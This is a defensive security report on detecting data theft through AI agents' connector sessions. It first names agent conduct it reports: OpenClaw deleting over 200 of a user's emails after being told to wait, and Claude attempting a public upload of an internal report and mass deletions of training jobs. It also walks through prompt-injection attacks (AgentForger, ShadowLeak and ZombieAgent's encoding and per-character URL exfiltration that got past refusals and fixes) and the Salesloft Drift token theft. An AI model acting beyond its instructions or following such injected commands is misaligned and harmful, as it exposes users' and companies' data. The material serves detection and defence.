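# Detecting data theft and other misuse through AI agents' connector sessions

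## What is a connector session, and what counts as misuse?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can read and change data in a person's other online accounts, including their mailbox, shared drive, team chat and customer database. A connector links the assistant to one of these services. OpenAI calls its connectors apps, and some connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common specification for connecting AI models to outside tools. After the user logs in to the service once and grants access, the assistant can work there as an agent, choosing and carrying out steps by itself. A connector session is the period in which an agent can act in a service with access the user has already granted.

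Anyone who gains control of a connector session to a mailbox doesn't need to break in, because the session already acts with the owner's credentials. The service accepts a request to steal data for the same reason it accepts a legitimate one. The two can only be distinguished by their circumstances, such as the time of day, the number of actions, the destination of the data or the steps that came before.

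### From consent to sent mail

The chain behind a request like "email this file to Ana" starts with a login that may be months old. In company workspaces, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an administrator first makes a connector available, and each user then signs in with the outside service and consents to a list of permissions. ChatGPT receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets an application act in a service for a user, and never receives the user's password. OAuth is the usual protocol for this kind of delegation.

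Every token has scopes, which define the actions it permits. Anthropic's setup instructions for administrators give Google's "drive.readonly" as an example. A token with only that scope can fetch the file but cannot share or delete it. Mailing the file requires a scope that covers sending, and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells users that this permission appears on Google's consent screen. Scopes are coarse, though, and permission to send mail covers any message to anyone, not just to Ana.

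The platform keeps two credentials. It stores a refresh token in encrypted form and uses it to make a short-lived access token when a call needs one. It holds the access token in memory during the call and then discards it. OpenAI says the refresh token is usually deleted when someone removes the user, switches the connector off, or takes away the user's permission in the service. It does not list closing the chat window or the end of the working day as reasons for deletion.

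When the user types the request, the language model turns it into a call, which is a tool's name and its parameters, such as "send_email" with an address in the "to" field. The model writes the parameters but never has the token, because OpenAI's platform keeps it out of prompts and uses it only for the call to the service. This makes it hard for an attacker to get the token from the model, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the model to write a different address in the "to" field.

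Gmail, or whichever service is at the other end, checks that the token is genuine and covers the action. It then sends the mail and returns a response, which the model reads before telling the user that the job is done. The token is a bearer credential, so anyone who presents it gets access. Every request with a valid token therefore appears to come from the user, and the service cannot tell who originated it or why. The network address helps only partly. OpenAI routes all connector traffic through its own address ranges, so legitimate and misdirected calls from the same agent both come from those ranges, but an intruder who uses a stolen token from another network may leave an address outside them.

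### Reading and writing

The errand for Ana takes several calls. The agent searches the drive, opens the file, and perhaps looks through old mail for Ana's address before sending anything. These earlier calls are read actions. A write action is a connector call that changes something in the service: sending, posting, sharing, creating, editing or deleting.

Anthropic's *Gmail* lists 24 tools for Claude's mail connector, six of which are read-only. Most of the other eighteen manage labels, drafts and spam marks. Three send mail out of the account ("send_message", "reply" and "forward"), and two put mail in the trash. Another, "create_filter", sets a standing rule for future mail, so a single call can have effects long after the run that made it has ended.

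Writes deserve closer monitoring than reads because data usually leaves through them, but hidden instructions enter through reads. Controls on one do not cover the other. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes constraints that restrict an agent's email to recipients at one domain, but these constraints do not filter what a service returns. An agent barred from searching for the word "confidential" can still receive a message containing it through another permitted search.

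The list of permitted writes grew during 2026. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) names Google Drive, Outlook, Gmail, SharePoint, Box, Dropbox and Asana among the tools ChatGPT can write to. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new write actions for those four services, some of them with changed scopes that administrators had to review. For a long time, Claude could search a Gmail account but not send from it. *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Powerdrill, dates the announcement of sending to 18 August 2026, and Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported the same change on the news site 9to5Google. Anthropic's support page confirms the capability but gives no date. Claude can send, reply to and forward mail; share, move and trash files in Drive;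 and create, update and delete calendar events. Anthropic's Slack connector can also post messages.

Such changes affect misuse detection. If the August date is right, an account's history before then contains no email that Claude sent through this connector, so the first legitimate one will stand out as new.

### Who approves, and what starts a run

A person may have to approve the model's call before it reaches the service. OpenAI's workspace agents, which a company's staff build and share for repeated tasks, have an explicit setting for this. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), write actions are set to "Always ask" by default, so they need human approval. Depending on the connector, the agent's builder can choose "Never ask" instead or set a rule for particular actions.

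Ordinary ChatGPT conversations have a separate scale of app permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the settings from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some connectors and accounts. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing sharing settings may need additional review. The June whitepaper states in one passage that ChatGPT requires confirmation before every external write, which appears to conflict with "Allow all actions". An investigator should not treat a completed write as proof that somebody approved it.

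The same caution applies to Claude. By default, it asks the user before sending mail, but in Auto mode an automated check reviews each action instead. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions. In a 22 October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

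Human approval may provide little protection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result, the testers were not working on their own projects, and programming commands are harder to judge than an email to a stranger. But the decline over a session is consistent with people approving prompts without reading them, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also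 happen with email prompts.

The other setting that matters is the trigger, which is whatever starts an agent's run. It can be a user's message, a schedule, a call from another program or an event in a connected service. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). Such a task pauses for the user's review if it reaches an action that needs approval, but otherwise it can run with nobody present. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, lists such triggers among the things an attacker would try to discover. If incoming mail starts the agent, an outsider can start it at any time by writing to the address.

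Some agents act under an account that doesn't belong to the person using them. A workspace agent can use the account of whoever runs it or a shared connection set up by its builder. In Slack, it must use a shared connection. OpenAI warns that if the builder connected a personal account, other people may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". The service's records may then attribute a colleague's request to the builder, who is a valid user but had no part in it. OpenAI recommends using a service account instead.

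### Three sources of misuse, and plain error

Misuse here means using a connector session for purposes the data's owner has not authorised, especially exfiltration (moving data to a place or person not authorised to have it) and destruction. Misuse has three sources.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, one message tells the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent forwards them. The user has done nothing wrong, and the token is authentic. Success rates vary a good deal by system. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against programming agents with browser tools. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or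 Sonnet 5 in Auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under its own automated review. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so the Claude result is little evidence of how these models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them.

An intruder who steals an OAuth token can call the service directly, without the agent. This also bypasses the approval prompt, which is part of the assistant. A stolen session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in, gives the intruder access to the assistant itself. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how a thief can use such a cookie to enter an AI service as the victim without a username, password or second login factor. The intruder can then tell the victim's agent to act on the connected services.

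The third source of misuse is the user. For example, an employee who is about to leave might ask the agent to collect the customer list and send it to a private address. The login, request and approval are all real, and only the purpose is wrong. Shared connections increase the risk because they can give a dishonest colleague the same access as the person who built the agent.

Agents also cause harm that nobody wanted. Anthropic reports two such cases from its own offices, both stopped by the automated check. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress. These were programming sessions, but the public upload would have looked like exfiltration because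 it sent a sensitive document to an outside destination. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Because these sessions were already flagged, the percentages don't give the rate in ordinary use. They do suggest that a detector of connector misuse will also pick up accidents, and that an alert alone will seldom show whether there was an attacker.

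MITRE's ATLAS has an entry for each of the two main harms, data theft and data destruction. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) covers an adversary using an agent's write tools to steal data. The tool's input parameters carry sensitive information to an inbox, document or server that the adversary controls, "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". Such actions include sending email, editing a document and updating a customer record. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) covers an adversary destroying data and files through tools that can change data, to interrupt access to systems and services. Both definitions require an adversary, so they don't cover agent error.

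The exfiltration entry also covers malicious tools, which fit the three sources badly. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient. In that case, the model has followed its instructions correctly and the user has asked for nothing wrong. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet define any artifacts (the digital objects it uses to relate attacks to countermeasures) for either technique, so although the two harms have agreed names, the catalogue does not give defenders a list of traces to look for.

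### Measuring a signal

A baseline is a record of an account's or agent's normal activity, which a detector compares with new activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline holds 1,000 legitimate emails, 20 of which went to an address the account had never used before. A detector that flags every email to a new address then has a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate events that it flags) of 2%. If 60% of malicious emails go to new addresses, a malicious email is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 times as likely to be flagged as a legitimate one. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by it. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, the probability that a flagged email is malicious is about one in 330.

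## How can an agent send, delete or post data as the user?

An agent with a working connector session can pass data to an outsider by emailing it, changing who may open a file, posting in a channel, writing to a place the outsider can already read, or putting the data into a web request. It can also delete data. Most public knowledge of these routes comes from security companies that staged the attacks themselves and sell products to defend against them. Their demonstrations prove that a route was open at the time, but not that criminals used it. Criminals have exploited connector credentials, however. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an August 2025 campaign against Salesforce accounts that used OAuth tokens from the Salesloft Drift integration. Those intruders used the tokens themselves and didn't need to trick an agent.

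### A message to an outside address

The agent can send data most directly through the mail tool. It finds the data, writes it into a message or attaches it, and enters an address that the attacker controls. The message comes from the user's real account, so it looks legitimate to the recipient's mail system. A copy normally stays in the sent folder, where anyone with access to the mailbox can see what was sent, when and to whom.

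Zenity's AgentForger attack used a link to build a whole agent, and it worked on OpenAI's workspace agents until June 2026. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1*, the victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have at least one connector authorised. The victim also had to click the link, which went to ChatGPT's own website and opened the agent builder. Staff normally use the builder to describe the agent they want and check its settings before publishing it, but here it carried out the instructions in the link as soon as the page loaded. Web developers know a simpler version of this attack as cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in browser perform an action the user didn't intend.

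In Zenity's test, the builder attached connectors that the victim had already authorised, so no consent screen appeared. It set approvals to "Never ask", published the agent and started it in preview mode, which still acts on the real accounts. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes twelve hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day. On each run, the agent searched the victim's Outlook mail for new instructions from the attacker's address, carried them out with the connected services, and emailed back the results.

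Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* reports that one order made the agent map the company's staff, roles, chat channels and current projects. Another made it search Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook in a single run, and it returned a term sheet for an acquisition, a board presentation with planned job cuts, and a staff list with pay data. The agent also found a password in Slack.

The victim saw no sign of the attack after the click, but it left traces. The workspace had a new agent with approvals turned off and a dozen schedules, and an outside address had been emailing short orders and receiving company documents in reply. Zenity argues that such activity looks like normal work. That is fair for any single step, since staff do build agents and email documents to outsiders, but it is less convincing for the whole sequence.

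Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity announced the flaw publicly on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which mentions a dozen test scenarios. Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but it doesn't hold OpenAI's records and could easily miss such a case. The fix closed one way of creating a hostile agent, but schedules, standing access to mail and the "Never ask" setting remain ordinary features of the product.

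A dishonest employee can use the same route without exploiting a software flaw. DTEX, which sells tools for detecting insider threats, tested this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. In the main test in *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, the tester gave the order from a phone through Dispatch, a feature that relays instructions to the agent on the desktop. Cowork opened Salesforce with a browser plugin, had Salesforce's own AI agent summarise the deals the company was at risk of losing, and pasted the summary into an Outlook draft. The run took 24 minutes. DTEX didn't try to have the draft sent, because it already knew that Cowork could do that.

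Cowork reached Salesforce through the employee's logged-in browser, not through a connector with its own OAuth token. The two look similar to an observer at Salesforce, because the requests belong to a session that the employee opened. Cowork's requests also come from the employee's own computer, so the network address is even less useful for detecting the agent than it is with a connector that runs on the AI company's servers.

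DTEX's monitoring program on the desktop couldn't read the original order, which the tester had given on the phone. It did record the programs that Cowork started, which formed much the same pattern in every test. It also captured the messages that the browser plugin sent to Anthropic, in which the agent described, almost word for word, the next button or field it was looking for. DTEX concludes from tests like these that agent activity is highly observable to anyone who watches behaviour. But the pattern of programs shows that Cowork is running, not that anyone is stealing data, and DTEX warns that the pattern will add noise wherever a company permits Cowork.

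CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports that these tests needed only simple, single prompts and no software bug. CyberScoop adds that a company that doesn't log prompts may be unable to tell afterwards whether the agent went wrong by itself or followed malicious instructions. Alex Desmond of DTEX told the outlet that this kind of work had taken a couple of hours six months earlier. The advisory contains no earlier measurement to support that comparison.

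### A changed sharing setting

Data can also leave without passing through the agent. The agent gives an outsider, or anyone with the link, access to a file, and the outsider downloads it later. The call contains little more than the file's identifier and the new permission, so a filter that searches outgoing text for confidential material finds nothing. An observer could see the permission change and, later, a download by someone outside the organisation. The permission stays in force after the agent's run ends, until somebody removes it.

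Claude's Google Drive connector can share files, so an attacker who controls the agent could share them too. In the closest case Zenity Labs tested, the forged agent invited an attendee controlled by the attacker to a calendar event. An invitation typically gives the attendee the event's title, description and any meeting link, and a rule that checks only email recipients would miss it. Zenity Labs mentions this test in passing and doesn't say what the attacker learned from it.

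### A post in a channel

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that data can easily be sent out through a connector that can post in Slack as its user, because connectors inherit the user's full permissions. However, the data reaches an outsider only if they can read the channel, which is possible when two companies share it, when it includes guests, or when the attacker already controls a member's account.

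Zenity's forged agent wrote to a group of the victim's colleagues in Microsoft Teams and asked them to confirm their login for a new sign-on system. The message linked to an imitation of Microsoft's login page. Zenity also tried phishing through Slack and requesting approval for a wire transfer of $242,500.

The Teams message came from a real colleague's account and stayed inside the company, so a monitor that looks for outside recipients would miss it. An observer could still find the post, which appears under the victim's name and links to an unfamiliar domain. If a colleague typed a password into the fake page, it would go straight from their browser to the attacker and would not appear in the connector's call records.

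### A record or document that outsiders can read

An attacker can steal data by having the agent write it somewhere the attacker can already read, such as a shared document, a support ticket, or a customer record that a partner company can open. This changes no permissions and sends no message. An observer sees only an edit, often to an item that many people edit anyway.

The security company Check Point found a shared place of this kind inside ChatGPT's infrastructure. Check Point Research published the finding on 8 September 2026 in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which uses the term "coerced insider" for an assistant that an outsider persuades to misuse access granted for legitimate reasons. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated computing environments without direct internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains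 that the containers still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal repository. Any container could attach text to an item in that repository, and any other container could read it, even one belonging to a different customer's account.

The attack began with a prompt or shared conversation that instructed the victim's ChatGPT to check the repository, where the attacker had left further instructions. In the demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email data through the victim's Gmail connector and passed it back to the attacker's session by the same path. It did this in one turn, while answering the victim's ordinary question.

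By this description, the data never went to an outside email address or website. Gmail could record that the connector had read some mail, but the victim's employer had no outgoing traffic to inspect because the transfer happened inside OpenAI's systems. Only OpenAI could see the text in the repository. How much the attacker could take depended on which connectors the victim had authorised.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, and OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the repository out of service. TechRadar describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims. Check Point warns that other platforms may have the same design. This is plausible, but its ChatGPT test is not evidence that any particular one does.

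Claude Cowork had a comparable weakness. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes how a malicious document could make Cowork send a user's local files to an outsider's account without further approval. The files were sent through Anthropic's file-upload service, the Files API. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and in mid-January 2026 it was updating the virtual machine in which Cowork runs to restrict its access to files.

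A theft through the Files API is hard to spot by monitoring the network, because the file goes to Anthropic's servers, which the company must already allow for Cowork to work. The transfer is suspicious because of the account that receives the file, which the network address doesn't reveal.

DTEX ran into a similar problem when it tested how a dishonest employee could transfer files. After receiving an instruction from the phone, Cowork packed selected files into an archive and sent it through the same Anthropic service, all within ten minutes. The monitoring program recorded that Cowork read the archive and opened a connection. It could not directly show which files Cowork had read beforehand, and it attributed the creation of the archive to a core Windows process instead of to Cowork. An investigator would know that an archive had left the computer but might have to reconstruct its contents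 from other evidence.

### A web request that carries data

A web address can contain data as well as a location. If an agent opens an address that points to an attacker's server and includes someone's name, the attacker can read the name in the server's log, whatever page the server returns. Opening a page isn't a write action, so rules that require approval for writes might not cover it.

*ShadowLeak*, by the network security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes gathering material for a report. The user had to have connected Gmail and allowed web search. The attacker sent the user an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read those instructions along with everything else. It took an employee's name and postal address from another message and sent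 both to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contained them. The user didn't have to click on anything, and nothing appeared on the screen.

Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. ChatGPT refused plain requests to send personal data out, and at first it searched the web for the suspicious URL instead of opening it. The attack became reliable only once the agent encoded the data before making the request, so the software that opened the page received a string that looked meaningless. Radware reports that the attack then succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. Encoded data would also get past a simple filter that looks for names and addresses in outgoing traffic.

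In ShadowLeak, the request that leaked the data came from OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI and the attacker could see it. A company's web gateway, browser policies and laptop monitoring software could not. Some earlier attacks leaked data when the user's own browser loaded an image, so the company's equipment could record the request. With ShadowLeak, the company could still find the malicious email in the mailbox and perhaps a record of what the connector had read.

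Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August by preventing ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around this restriction. The attacker gave the agent a large set of complete addresses, and the agent sent the data one character at a time by choosing which ones to open. This makes the theft easier to notice for anyone who can see the requests, since a 40-character text takes about 40 of them, but these requests also came from OpenAI's servers.

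The instructions could arrive in an email, as before, or in a file that the user gave to ChatGPT. In one variant, the agent collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server then emailed the same malicious instructions to each address. These messages would not appear in the victim's sent folder because they did not come from the victim's account.

Another variant lasted beyond a single conversation by using ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps information about the user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. A single shared file could plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT consult the attacker's email before answering every later message from the user. An investigator who looks only at the conversation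 where the data was stolen would miss the cause, which could be a file from a much older chat. Radware also used the memory feature to damage data, altering a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. The findings became public on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that, after the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. This should keep the agent away from a server that an attacker has just set up. According to the same news report, the cycle of repair and workaround is likely to continue, and the step from ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent is an example of it. Radware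 presents both attacks as its own demonstrations and describes no theft from real users.

### Deletion

The clearest documented case of deletion happened without an attacker. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had quickly deleted mail from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw is an autonomous assistant that people can connect to their mail and calendar. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post.

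TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

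Accounts differ on how much of Yue's mail the agent deleted. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, the entry title on the *Summer Yue* page describes only a reported attempt by the agent to delete her mail. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), spoke of the entire inbox. The story rests on Yue's own account. She had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so the deletion very probably happened, but the number of messages has not been independently confirmed.

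Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to trust the agent with her full inbox after a trial on a small one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives context compaction as the likely cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job exceeds the limit, the program compresses earlier material. The order to wait may have been lost in the compression. Yue had also removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wasn't sure she had found them all. Her safeguard was a sentence in the agent's instructions. A setting that the platform enforces outside the model should be harder to lose, although AgentForger showed that an attacker could sometimes switch off such a setting.

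Yue had planned to delete some mail after reviewing the agent's suggestions, so some of the same deletions could have been legitimate if she had approved them. They were wrong because she had told the agent to wait, and a record of the calls alone would not include that instruction.

An attacker could deliberately order an agent to delete data. According to The Decoder, the instructions in the AgentForger link turned off approval for reading, writing and deleting, but none of the tasks that Zenity Labs describes involves deletion. Deletion could also hide a theft, for instance if the agent removed its message from the sent folder. DTEX claims that an agent taking orders from a phone can collect data, send it out and cover its tracks in under half an hour, but neither of the two runs it describes in detail shows the agent covering its tracks.

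## What did a real theft through connector tokens look like in the logs?

In the Salesloft Drift campaign of August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy Salesforce records from hundreds of companies. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and its maker, Salesloft, held the tokens for its customers' accounts. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that the intruders got in with stolen tokens. They used the tokens in their own scripts and did not mislead the agent into copying the records.

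No customer could have seen the intruder steal the tokens. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens there. A customer's own records of the attack begin when somebody presented one of those tokens to Salesforce.

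### Cloudflare's timeline

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims. It used Salesforce to manage support cases and Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published the intruder's actions with UTC times to the second.

| Date, August 2025 | Time (UTC) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 9 | 11:51:13 | Tried to verify a Cloudflare API token, and failed |
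| Tuesday 12 | 22:14:08 | Logged in to Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential, then listed the types of record |
| Wednesday 13 | 19:33:02 to 19:33:11 | Logged in, looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| Thursday 14 | 00:17:40 to 00:18:00 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| Thursday 14 | 04:34:39 | Queried the history of case teams, up to 5,000 rows |
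| Thursday 14 | 11:09:14 to 11:09:22 | Checked that this was a live system, listed 20 recently active users and looked up the API's limits |
| Saturday 16 | 19:26:37 to 19:28:08 | Logged in and counted the support cases |
| Sunday 17 | 11:11:23 to 11:11:55 | Logged in from a new address and counted the cases again |
| Sunday 17 | 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Copied the text of the cases in a bulk job |
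| Sunday 17 | 11:15:42 | Deleted the bulk job |

The probe on 9 August happened outside the system from which the intruder later stole data. Cloudflare's narrative describes it as a check against the Salesforce API, but the path it gives belongs to Cloudflare's own token verification service. Cloudflare had issued the token to a customer, and the intruder may have found it in another Drift victim's data.

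The bulk job used a Salesforce interface for moving large numbers of records in the background. The job copied the case text, without attachments, in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Customers sometimes paste passwords and access keys into support cases, and these were probably the target. The intruder searched the stolen data for such credentials, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from it.

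The query on 13 August had already returned case data, so the loss began before the bulk job. An alert at the first login would have come about 21 hours before that query and four and a half days before the bulk job.

### Which signals could have fired before the export?

The Cloudflare write-up doesn't describe the alerts Cloudflare had in place or the Drift account's normal activity, so any claim that a signal would have fired there is an inference from the timeline.

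Time of day would probably have been a poor sign of the theft. At Cloudflare's San Francisco headquarters, it was 3:14 p.m. on a Tuesday at the first login and 12:33 p.m. on a Wednesday at the second. The query on case teams came at 9:34 p.m. and the bulk job at 4:11 a.m. A rule based on Californian office hours could have flagged the case-team query, more than three days before the bulk job. But people use a website chatbot at all hours, so a time-of-day model might have had no quiet period in which activity would look unusual.

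How the theft appeared in the logs also depends on whose account the token belonged to. Permiso, a security company that responded to such incidents, describes a separate token for each salesperson in *Anatomy of the Salesloft Breach*. Mitiga, another incident-response company, describes one dedicated user for the Drift chatbot in *ShinyHunters and UNC6395* (2025). Activity at night would probably stand out more in a salesperson's account than in a chatbot's, which may be active at night anyway.

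The final preparations and the export at Cloudflare fell on a Saturday and a Sunday, so a weekend rule could have fired at 19:26 on 16 August, almost 16 hours before the bulk job. But *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a compilation of about thirty companies' statements, dates the access at Toast and Pantheon to 12–15 August, a Tuesday to a Friday. If those dates are right, a weekend rule would have caught nothing at either company. The intruder may have picked Sunday because fewer people would be watching Cloudflare's systems, but a campaign against hundreds of companies over at least eleven days would have included a weekend anyway.

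Volume gave little warning because most of the preparation returned very little data. A count, for example, returns one number however many records it covers. A rule that alerts on a large number of rows might have fired on the 13 August query, since Cloudflare describes the response as one of the larger ones, but data was already leaving by then. *Three Minutes, Fourteen Days*, an analysis by Kovrr, which sells AI risk software, goes a little too far in arguing that such a rule would have missed the whole incident.

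The bulk job was the most obvious sign of a large export, but a detector that waited for it would have had little more than three minutes to respond. Permiso notes that ordinary user accounts rarely run bulk exports, so the start of such a job could be a signal even before its size is known. It is unclear whether the logs would have made this kind of detection possible. Kovrr could not determine whether Salesforce's Event Monitoring, a paid logging product, records this kind of bulk job because the documentation was too contradictory, while Permiso names a bulk event that security teams should watch.

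Checking for unfamiliar client software could have given a much earlier warning. Software that calls an API normally identifies itself with a client string. Larsen and colleagues list four such strings from the campaign. Two belong to general-purpose Python libraries, one refers to Salesforce's command-line tool, and the fourth is "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which Google classes as malicious. If Drift normally used a different string, a rule that flags new ones could have fired at the first login on 12 August. The date is uncertain because Cloudflare doesn't match the strings to particular requests. The caller also chooses the string, so an intruder who knew Drift's usual one could have copied it.

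The source IP address was the strongest early signal. Clari/Salesloft told other software companies that Drift's traffic should come only from a published list of addresses, and to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect. The first address the intruder used at Cloudflare is on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses. Checking it against Drift's published list could therefore have raised an alert at 22:14:08 on 12 August, before the intruder had read any cases.

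A detector that compared only hosting companies would have performed far worse. Permiso reports that Drift normally connected from AWS, so the intruder's use of DigitalOcean, another hosting company, clearly departed from the baseline. But the first address the intruder used against Cloudflare also belonged to AWS. The detector would probably have accepted everything until the login from DigitalOcean on 17 August, 33 seconds before the bulk job started.

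The intruder tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells login systems. In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta credits an IP address restriction with blocking the attempts. This is an observed result, but Okta has an interest in reporting it. The restriction didn't alert anyone, and Okta found the attempts only when it reviewed its logs after learning of the compromise. Okta adds that many online services don't offer such a restriction. Even where they do, it wouldn't stop a misled agent, because the agent's requests come from the usual addresses.

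Other victims could have looked for Tor, a network that relays traffic to hide where it comes from. Eighteen of the twenty addresses that Larsen and colleagues published are Tor exit nodes, where that traffic rejoins the ordinary internet. Cloudflare lists only the two hosting addresses, so a Tor rule would probably not have helped it. Mitiga says that Tor traffic through Drift prompted its own investigation well before the news became public, but gives no date. Its analysts first had to find out what Drift was and whether the traffic was normal. Mitiga's account needs some caution. It reports no trace of the intruder in Google Workspace, but Google had confirmed six weeks earlier that the intruder used Drift tokens to read a very small number of mailboxes there on 9 August.

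An alert based on the type of query could also have fired early. On 12 August, the intruder asked Salesforce for a list of every type of record, and on 14 August it counted accounts, contacts and users within 13 seconds. Larsen and colleagues found similar counts at other victims. Kovrr proposes an alert when an integration connects from an unfamiliar address or client and also queries an unusually wide range of records. It expects that this rule would have fired on the counts, more than three days before the bulk job. But Kovrr blanked out the thresholds in the published rule, so outsiders can't estimate its false-positive rate. Legitimate software may also list record types or check API limits, so these queries would be much more suspicious from an integration that had never made them before.

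Some queries were nearly identical across victims. A request for 20 recently active users appears in both Google's sample and Cloudflare's findings, with the same fields in the same order. Searching logs for that exact text would produce very few false positives, but it would be possible only after an earlier victim had shared the query. Salesloft published a sample query that it describes as a search for known patterns of secrets. Permiso thinks the intruder avoided searching for credentials inside Salesforce so as not to set off alerts, but given Salesloft's sample, that can't be true of every victim.

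### The deleted job

At 11:15:42 on 17 August, 24 seconds after the export ended, the intruder deleted the bulk job. Salesforce normally keeps a finished job for several days, during which an administrator can find it. Cloudflare says the deletion hid the main evidence, but its staff could reconstruct the attack from "residual logs". Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder had also deleted query jobs at other victims, without affecting the logs.

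The attacker deleted the export job to remove evidence, but the deletion was itself a request to Salesforce and left new evidence. Permiso recommends an alert when someone deletes an export job soon after it finishes. At Cloudflare, this alert could only have fired after the export finished, but it might have done so within seconds. The company could then have started looking for exposed credentials on 17 August.

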